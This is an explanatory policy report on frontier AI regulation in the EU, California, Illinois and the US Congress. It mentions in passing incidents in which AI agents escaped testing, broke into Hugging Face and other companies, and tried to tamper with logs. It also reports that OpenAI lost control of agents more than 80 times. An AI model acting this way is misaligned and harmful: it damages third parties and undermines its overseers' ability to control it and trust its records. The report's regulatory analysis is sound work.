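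The Act states developers' duties in a few sentences, and a much longer code of practice explains how to meet them. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by December it appears to have used only the mildest, the power to ask questions.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equally capable or influential. The Act presumes high impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. The Commission can make its decision on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel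 of independent experts. The factors it considers include the size of the model and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The threshold will also catch more ordinary models as training runs grow. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the category as the most advanced models of their time, which then came from a handful of companies. The Commission can change the threshold and, under the Act's preamble, should do so as algorithms and hardware improve (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

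A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Developers reserve chips well before a large training run, so they will often know early enough that they have to give notice before the run ends.

Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

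### The code and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which came out in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

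Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the chapter states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. Fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the code, although a company that ignored a code it had signed would struggle to show that it had met its legal duties some other way.

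The Commission's list from September 2026 has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese developers.

A company that hasn't signed the code has the same legal duties as one that has. It can use its own methods to meet them, but must persuade the Commission that those methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

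### From the framework to the decision on risk

A signatory first writes a safety framework, the kind of document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the company must use the framework to define tiers of risk and the safeguards required at each. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed.

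The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of each company's framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year after a release, and sooner if an event such as a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks from one of its models are not acceptable. It must also explain what changed in each new version and why. These rules make it harder for a company to leave an outdated framework in place. The age of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't show that OpenAI broke the code, though, because the company covers its European duties in a separate document.

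While a model is in development, the company runs quick tests, often automated, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or whenever more people get access to the model. If the results are worrying, it investigates further. At a minimum, it must complete a full assessment before release, identifying the risks, analysing each one and deciding whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

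The company can't leave out risks it would prefer not to consider. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that the Commission says developers must address, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. This list covers more than some companies' own frameworks do. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI dropped manipulation from its main framework in 2025. Both companies signed the code, so they must assess these risks anyway.

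Each company that signs the code decides how much risk is acceptable. The code requires measurable risk tiers, a safety margin for errors in testing, and a written justification, but it sets no maximum probability of disaster. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories base their decisions about development, release and use on whether they consider the risks acceptable.

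This commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers "development" as well as release. Anthropic has dropped its own general pledge to pause, but it remains a signatory to the code. In Europe, it is therefore still committed to going ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, with no exception for when a rival is careless. How much this restrains the company depends on how much risk it is willing to call acceptable.

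### The model report and outside evaluation

For each model, the signatory sends the AI Office a report that describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. The report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. It is due by the time of release, but the company may send it up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and promptly supplies an interim version with its main reasons. The public may therefore start using the model before the AI Office has the full report. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

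The code also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model the company has already assessed and found acceptable. A developer's most capable new model would rarely qualify. The second applies if the company starts looking early and still can't find suitable evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations do this work, so a company could honestly claim the second exception fairly often.

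The code requires that evaluators have adequate access and time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks. SecureBio had four days with Astra before its release, and Apollo Research had three. These short tests don't prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example rather than a minimum and OpenAI's own staff had longer. But they fall so far below the example that OpenAI should have a good explanation, and the AI Office can ask for it.

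The company still chooses its evaluators, and they can't block a release. But the AI Office will see any reports they produce, or the company's reasons for not using evaluators. That is an improvement on voluntary testing, in which a developer can disclose nothing.

### Security and serious incidents

A signatory must decide which attackers to defend against, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing, and protect the model accordingly. This duty lasts until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

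The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The initial deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, so they have little effect if it doesn't monitor its models closely enough to notice.

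The duties under the Act and the code fall due at different points in a model's development:

| When | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| When it learns that a model will cross the threshold, often during training | Notify the Commission within two weeks, and complete the framework within four weeks of that notice |
| During training | Run quick tests at the chosen points, reduce the risks they reveal and protect the weights |
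| Before release | Have the framework complete at least two weeks ahead, carry out the full assessment, use outside evaluators unless an exception applies, and judge the risks acceptable |
| At release | Send the AI Office the model report, or an interim version |
| After release | Monitor the model's use, report serious incidents and keep the report and framework up to date |

### The Commission's powers

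The Commission will usually begin with a request for information, which can cover any document it needs to check whether a developer complies. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

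Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't study how officials test its model. METR had to negotiate for its access at Anthropic, whereas the Commission can order a developer to provide access, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

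The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have worked under contract for any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert who doesn't seem independent. Because the Commission chooses the experts, they have little incentive to please the company. But many of the best-qualified candidates have worked with the developers, so the Commission may have to choose between independence and experience.

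If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

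The regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. The Commission also needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Developers do not need its approval to release a model, so a release goes ahead unless the Commission stops it.

The emergency power resembles the American export order against Claude Fable 5, but it has a clearer legal basis, because the European regulation is about dangerous models and specifies what the Commission has to show. Developers can therefore predict somewhat better when the Commission might act. However, the power applies to the European market, and the Act doesn't expressly allow the Commission to halt a training run in California.

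### The first requests for information

The Commission began by talking to the companies. Shortly before the new powers took effect, the Financial Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed officials about their models' attacks on other companies.

The AI Office then sent formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which seems less likely because it was a Saturday. In one set, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

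The AI Office didn't say which companies had received the safety questions. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models, according to the European Commission.

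All the companies answered the August requests. On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that she still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. If so, even honest companies will fail to report some incidents, and the Commission will need to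 examine how companies monitor their models as well as what they report.

Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said investigations were possible. As of December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have used its powers to evaluate or restrict a model or to fine a developer. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this is not strong evidence that it is unwilling to act.

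### Whether the Act covers testing

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubt about whether the Act applies to testing, and some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority.

They have a reasonable case. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents did attack a real company. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to leave the test.

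There are also good arguments that the Act's research exception is limited. It covers only what happens before release, so it offers little protection to a company that tests a model it already sells. The Act also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing they did before release fell under the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, considers four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, and examines the research exception as one of the main obstacles to such readings.

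Signatories have promised to manage risks throughout development, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could ask OpenAI to honour the code during testing but might be unable to fine the company for breaking it. The Commission faces another difficulty because the Hugging Face break-in took place in July. As Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* points out, developers' duties had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not yet investigate or fine anyone.

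### Objections to the European approach

Critics object that a developer that sets its own level of acceptable risk can set it to match whatever risk its next model poses. The code limits this by requiring the company to justify its risk tiers to the Commission, which can reject the justification. The company's framework must also be "state-of-the-art", so a company with much looser tiers than its competitors would have to explain why. Until the Commission rejects a justification in a real case, however, nobody knows how much risk it will tolerate, and developers will presumably assume the answer that suits them.

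According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The code is less strict and lets a company release a model with very dangerous abilities if it judges that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra. A rule like Virkkunen's could backfire by giving companies a reason to stop admitting that their models are dangerous.

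The AI Office may also have too few specialists to challenge the companies. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it had more than 140 employees before its new powers began, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They have to supervise every developer that sells an advanced model in Europe, and those developers can pay far higher salaries.

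The Commission has tried to compensate by bringing in outsiders. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 experts, who can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers. These measures should help, though most panel members have other jobs, mainly in universities. Judging by METR's short investigation at OpenAI, 40 people with compulsory access could investigate a few cases well but probably couldn't check every model report closely.

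The burden might also lead companies to release models later in Europe, or not at all. This has happened under other European laws. Apple, for example, brought its AI features to European iPhones months after their American launch and blamed the EU's competition rules. There is no comparable public evidence about the code. Its paperwork alone shouldn't cause a long delay, because companies don't have to wait for the AI Office to respond.

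If the AI Office came to expect 20 business days of outside testing, a company that now allows three or four would have to start testing earlier or release later. Some of that delay would be worthwhile, since very short tests are often inconclusive. If a company launched elsewhere first, European customers would get the model later but still face some of the risk, because a model sold only in America can be used to attack a company in Europe.

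## California's safety law and Illinois's yearly audits

SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Each developer still decides what goes into its framework. The European Commission can inspect a model or take it off the market, but SB 53 gives no official those powers.

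New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. In November 2026, Newsom published proposals under which the state would write the standards itself and could shut down a dangerous model.

### Who SB 53 covers

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and be exempt from most of the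 duties.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

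This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. But slow damage from many small incidents doesn't count under either.

### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and incident response. The law doesn't specify what the approach has to be, so a company could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it uses them when it sees fit.

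The developer must review the framework every year and can change it at any time, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would let a company drop a promise, as Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, if it explained why.

By the time it releases a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish this in a system card. It can remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

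SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The ban could be more useful than the federal rules on deceptive business practices, because California probably wouldn't have to show that a statement affected consumers' choices.

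### Internal use and incident reports

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to someone outside the company, so a model that only employees use needs no public report. But a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

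The office keeps these summaries confidential, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public-records law. Someone outside the company does learn about its internal models this way, which is rare. But the office sees only what the company chose to summarise, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the underlying tests.

Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

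The definition of such an incident is narrow, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Three of its four categories require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in, and nothing suggests a billion dollars of damage. The fourth category covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in arguably qualifies because OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during a hacking test, but OpenAI could dispute whether the agents were deceiving the company and whether catastrophic risk rose. The best-known AI incident of 2026 is therefore a borderline case, which is a weakness in the law.

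### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and, every month, tell the person who made a report what they are doing about it.

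The law does not protect these employees when they report to outside evaluators. It may therefore do little for someone in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, since the company objected to what they had shared during an outside collaboration. It also protects only current employees.

A large developer that breaks the reporting rules or its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A single penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, even for the smallest company in this group. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a developer in a hurry might still consider them cheap.

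### The first year

SB 53 was meant both to restrain companies and to give lawmakers evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes lawmakers' dilemma. Acting too early might lock in rules that don't work, but waiting might expose the public to serious harm. California therefore let companies design their own safety practices and required them to disclose evidence that officials could check.

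Risks that had been hypothetical were documented in the law's first year, when models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Ziosi and her co-authors call the law a critical first step, but think California needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. Since the report, one author has moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have an interest in the subject.

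The public can't yet see how well the reporting works. The office's first annual report on incidents is due from January 2027. That report and the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers will contain only anonymous, combined information.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company then refused to give details and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

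OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI has a point about being singled out, because Anthropic's models also attacked other companies during tests, but this doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's own testing was unsafe.

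The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and are not specific to AI. These laws are more useful to Bonta because SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its safety rules, and he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If he won, a court could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which is the closest California law currently comes to a stop order. But such a case could take years.

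The dispute over the subpoenas also supports the Carnegie paper's argument about incidents. Whatever OpenAI reported under SB 53, the attorney general still felt he had to sue to find out what had happened.

### New York and Illinois

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm, large developers will also have to make disclosures similar to registering with the state, name responsible contacts and help pay for running the system. Like California, New York doesn't require an audit.

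Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must check whether the company complies with the act and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The act became law in July 2026 and mostly takes effect in January 2027. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later.

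The auditor may not have any financial interest in the developer. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Developers in Illinois will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

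The audits should be useful outside Illinois too. A large developer will probably use much the same framework in all three states, so a Californian could read the Illinois report to find out whether the company keeps promises it also made in California.

### Following a framework and having a good one

The Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its framework, but mostly leaves out the harder question of whether the framework is good enough.

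OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 illustrates the difference. OpenAI would probably have passed an audit of that decision against its Preparedness Framework, because the Safety Advisory Group had made its recommendation and the company's leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient, as the framework requires.

An auditor who judged the framework itself would have asked how reliable a Critical model's safeguards need to be. The framework doesn't specify this, so the auditor couldn't have said whether the jailbreaks OpenAI had found in Astra were reason enough to withhold it, and could reasonably have concluded that the framework was too vague to show when a model should stay unreleased. OpenAI could therefore pass the first audit and fail the second on the same evidence.

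Compliance audits also give companies a reason to make vague commitments. A developer that promises 20 days of outside testing and allows only 15 fails its audit, but it could hardly fail if it had promised only "appropriate" testing.

Even so, checking compliance is worthwhile. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies before the Hugging Face break-in. If that is true, an auditor checking whether staff followed them might have noticed in time. Judging whether safeguards are adequate is also difficult without an agreed standard, since one auditor might accept what another would reject. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and auditors have no obvious authority to decide this for the public.

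### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies law and AI, has proposed dividing this work through a regulatory market. She described the idea in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents for driverless cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government checks the regulators' results and can revoke their licences.

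Officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, and specialists would work out how to test for it. Private regulators would have the same advantages in pay and speed as the standards body Demis Hassabis proposed. They would also compete, so a regulator that found a cheaper way to secure the same safety would win customers.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield proposes that the government revoke the licence of any regulator that fails to secure the required outcome. This could work well for driverless cars, because officials can count crashes, but it is much less convincing for catastrophic risks. A lenient regulator and a strict one might both go ten years without a disaster, and if one did happen, revoking the licence would come too late to prevent it. The government would have to judge regulators by their methods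 instead, so it would need some of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, originally resembled Hadfield's idea. In an early version, private bodies would have certified AI models, and developers of certified models might have gained some protection from lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). By January 2026, the bill also included a state commission on AI standards and safety. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a version in which an audit could either check compliance with state law or assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind of audit could have addressed adequacy.

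None of these features survived in the final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". The agency must consider whether they have the expertise to assess the risks of AI models and how they handle conflicts of interest. It must also set up procedures for suspending them, for example over false statements or lapses in cybersecurity. Verification organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

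No developer has to hire one of these organisations, which is the main difference from a regulatory market. The law also doesn't set an outcome that the organisations must secure. An assessment has little legal benefit, because an audit under the state's criteria is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but doesn't decide the case. A developer that expects a bad result therefore has good reason not to ask for one.

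AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates auditors who check whether companies have the controls they need to comply with state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell such audits. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

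Registered auditors may not look for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An earlier version would have required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, whichever came first. The gap doesn't appear in the final summary. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period like this, and it would have been a useful protection in such a small field.

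California has written rules for auditors, but no frontier developer in the state has to hire one. Illinois started by requiring audits, and developers there will need auditors a year before California has to open its register.

### The November proposals

In a September 2026 executive order, Newsom told agencies to implement both laws faster and asked a group of experts, including Hadfield, how to strengthen SB 53. He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set the standards, license the verification organisations and require developers to use those organisations. This would add most of the features of a regulatory market that SB 813 lacks.

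None of this is binding, and most of it would need new legislation:

| Proposal | Current law | What the legislature would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safety standards set by the state | Each developer writes its own framework | Authorise binding standards |
| Independent testing during training, development and deployment | Developers don't have to hire a verification organisation | Require it, and create a licence that the state can revoke |
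| Emergency shutdown of dangerous models | No official can order it | Create the power and a way to challenge it in court |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Large developers report privately on risks from internal use | Create a power to cap it, and require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | 15 days | Shorten the deadline |
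| Protection for whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees | Current employees who work on serious risks | Extend the protection |

Verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Under such a rule, officials could have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on its pace. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An evaluator assigned by the state would have less to lose by writing a critical report.

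To order an emergency shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises an Anadolu Agency report, the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. These conditions are much clearer than anything the US government published when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

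The power would be useful only if officials heard about the danger in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and according to Bonta, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Even with a 48-hour reporting deadline, the report would have come too late to stop the attack. An order could still have kept OpenAI from resuming similar tests until it had fixed the problem.

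Limits on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest part to design. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input. Today's developers could say they don't do this, because people still choose the goals and approve the results. A cap based on this definition might therefore take effect only after AI was doing nearly all of the work. A cap on the computing that AI systems use for research would be easier to check, but might block harmless work, including safety research. Disclosure is a sensible place to start, since officials can't set a reasonable limit without knowing how much research AI systems already do.

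Newsom has changed his position considerably. In 2024, he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo yearly outside audits. One of his objections was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide how much of the plan to support. Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His promise did not include state standards, compulsory testing or limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but it did not endorse the proposals.

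Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, so a bill signed in 2027 would probably not apply until 2028 unless lawmakers treated it as urgent. Congress could override state law before then.

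## Bills in the US Congress: audits, stop orders and approval before release

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. By December 2026, its members had written one detailed bill that would let a federal official stop a model. They had also written several narrower bills and outlined a number of others. Anthropic had circulated its own draft. Some of these proposals would override state laws, including California's SB 53 and Illinois's audit requirements.

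The proposals are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose an outside audit finds that a model gives serious help with making a biological weapon, including steps that nobody could find in public sources. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks because it believes its safeguards will block such requests. The proposals differ on who must hear about the finding, how soon, who can stop the release and what they have to prove.

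### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June, which was split into 11 bills.

Like SB 53, the bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it sorts developers partly by what they spend. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue. A start-up with billions from investors and modest sales would therefore count as large, even though most of SB 53 doesn't apply to it. It could avoid the strictest duties, which apply only to very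 large developers. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which is odd because better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that they do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. Illinois mostly leaves out this assessment of adequacy, and California has made it optional.

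"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a legal standard of acceptable risk, which the European code and SB 53 both lack, but it would be hard to apply. A model with a one in a thousand chance of causing 10 million deaths has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. The developer could try to justify this risk by predicting that the model's medical discoveries would save more lives, and the verification organisation would have to decide whether to believe the prediction. A cap on the probability of disaster would at least stop developers from using optimistic forecasts to justify extra risk.

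In the example, the developer itself might not have to report the dangerous test result quickly. It would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition covers only unauthorised access to the weights, harm that has already happened, loss of control, and deception by the model. The verification organisation, however, would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concluded that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". If it saw no imminent risk but could no longer stand by an earlier favourable report, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer.

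Who learns of the discovery, and when, depends on which auditor made it. The yearly compliance auditor reports to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report. The bill doesn't require that auditor to warn the government, so at a developer that is large but not very large, the finding could stay inside the company until after the release.

Once the Secretary knew, he could issue a provisional order if he made a preliminary determination that the risk was imminent. The order could suspend the model's release, development or internal use. He would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days. To stop the model for longer, he would have to make a written finding based on facts. He could then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew it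 by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

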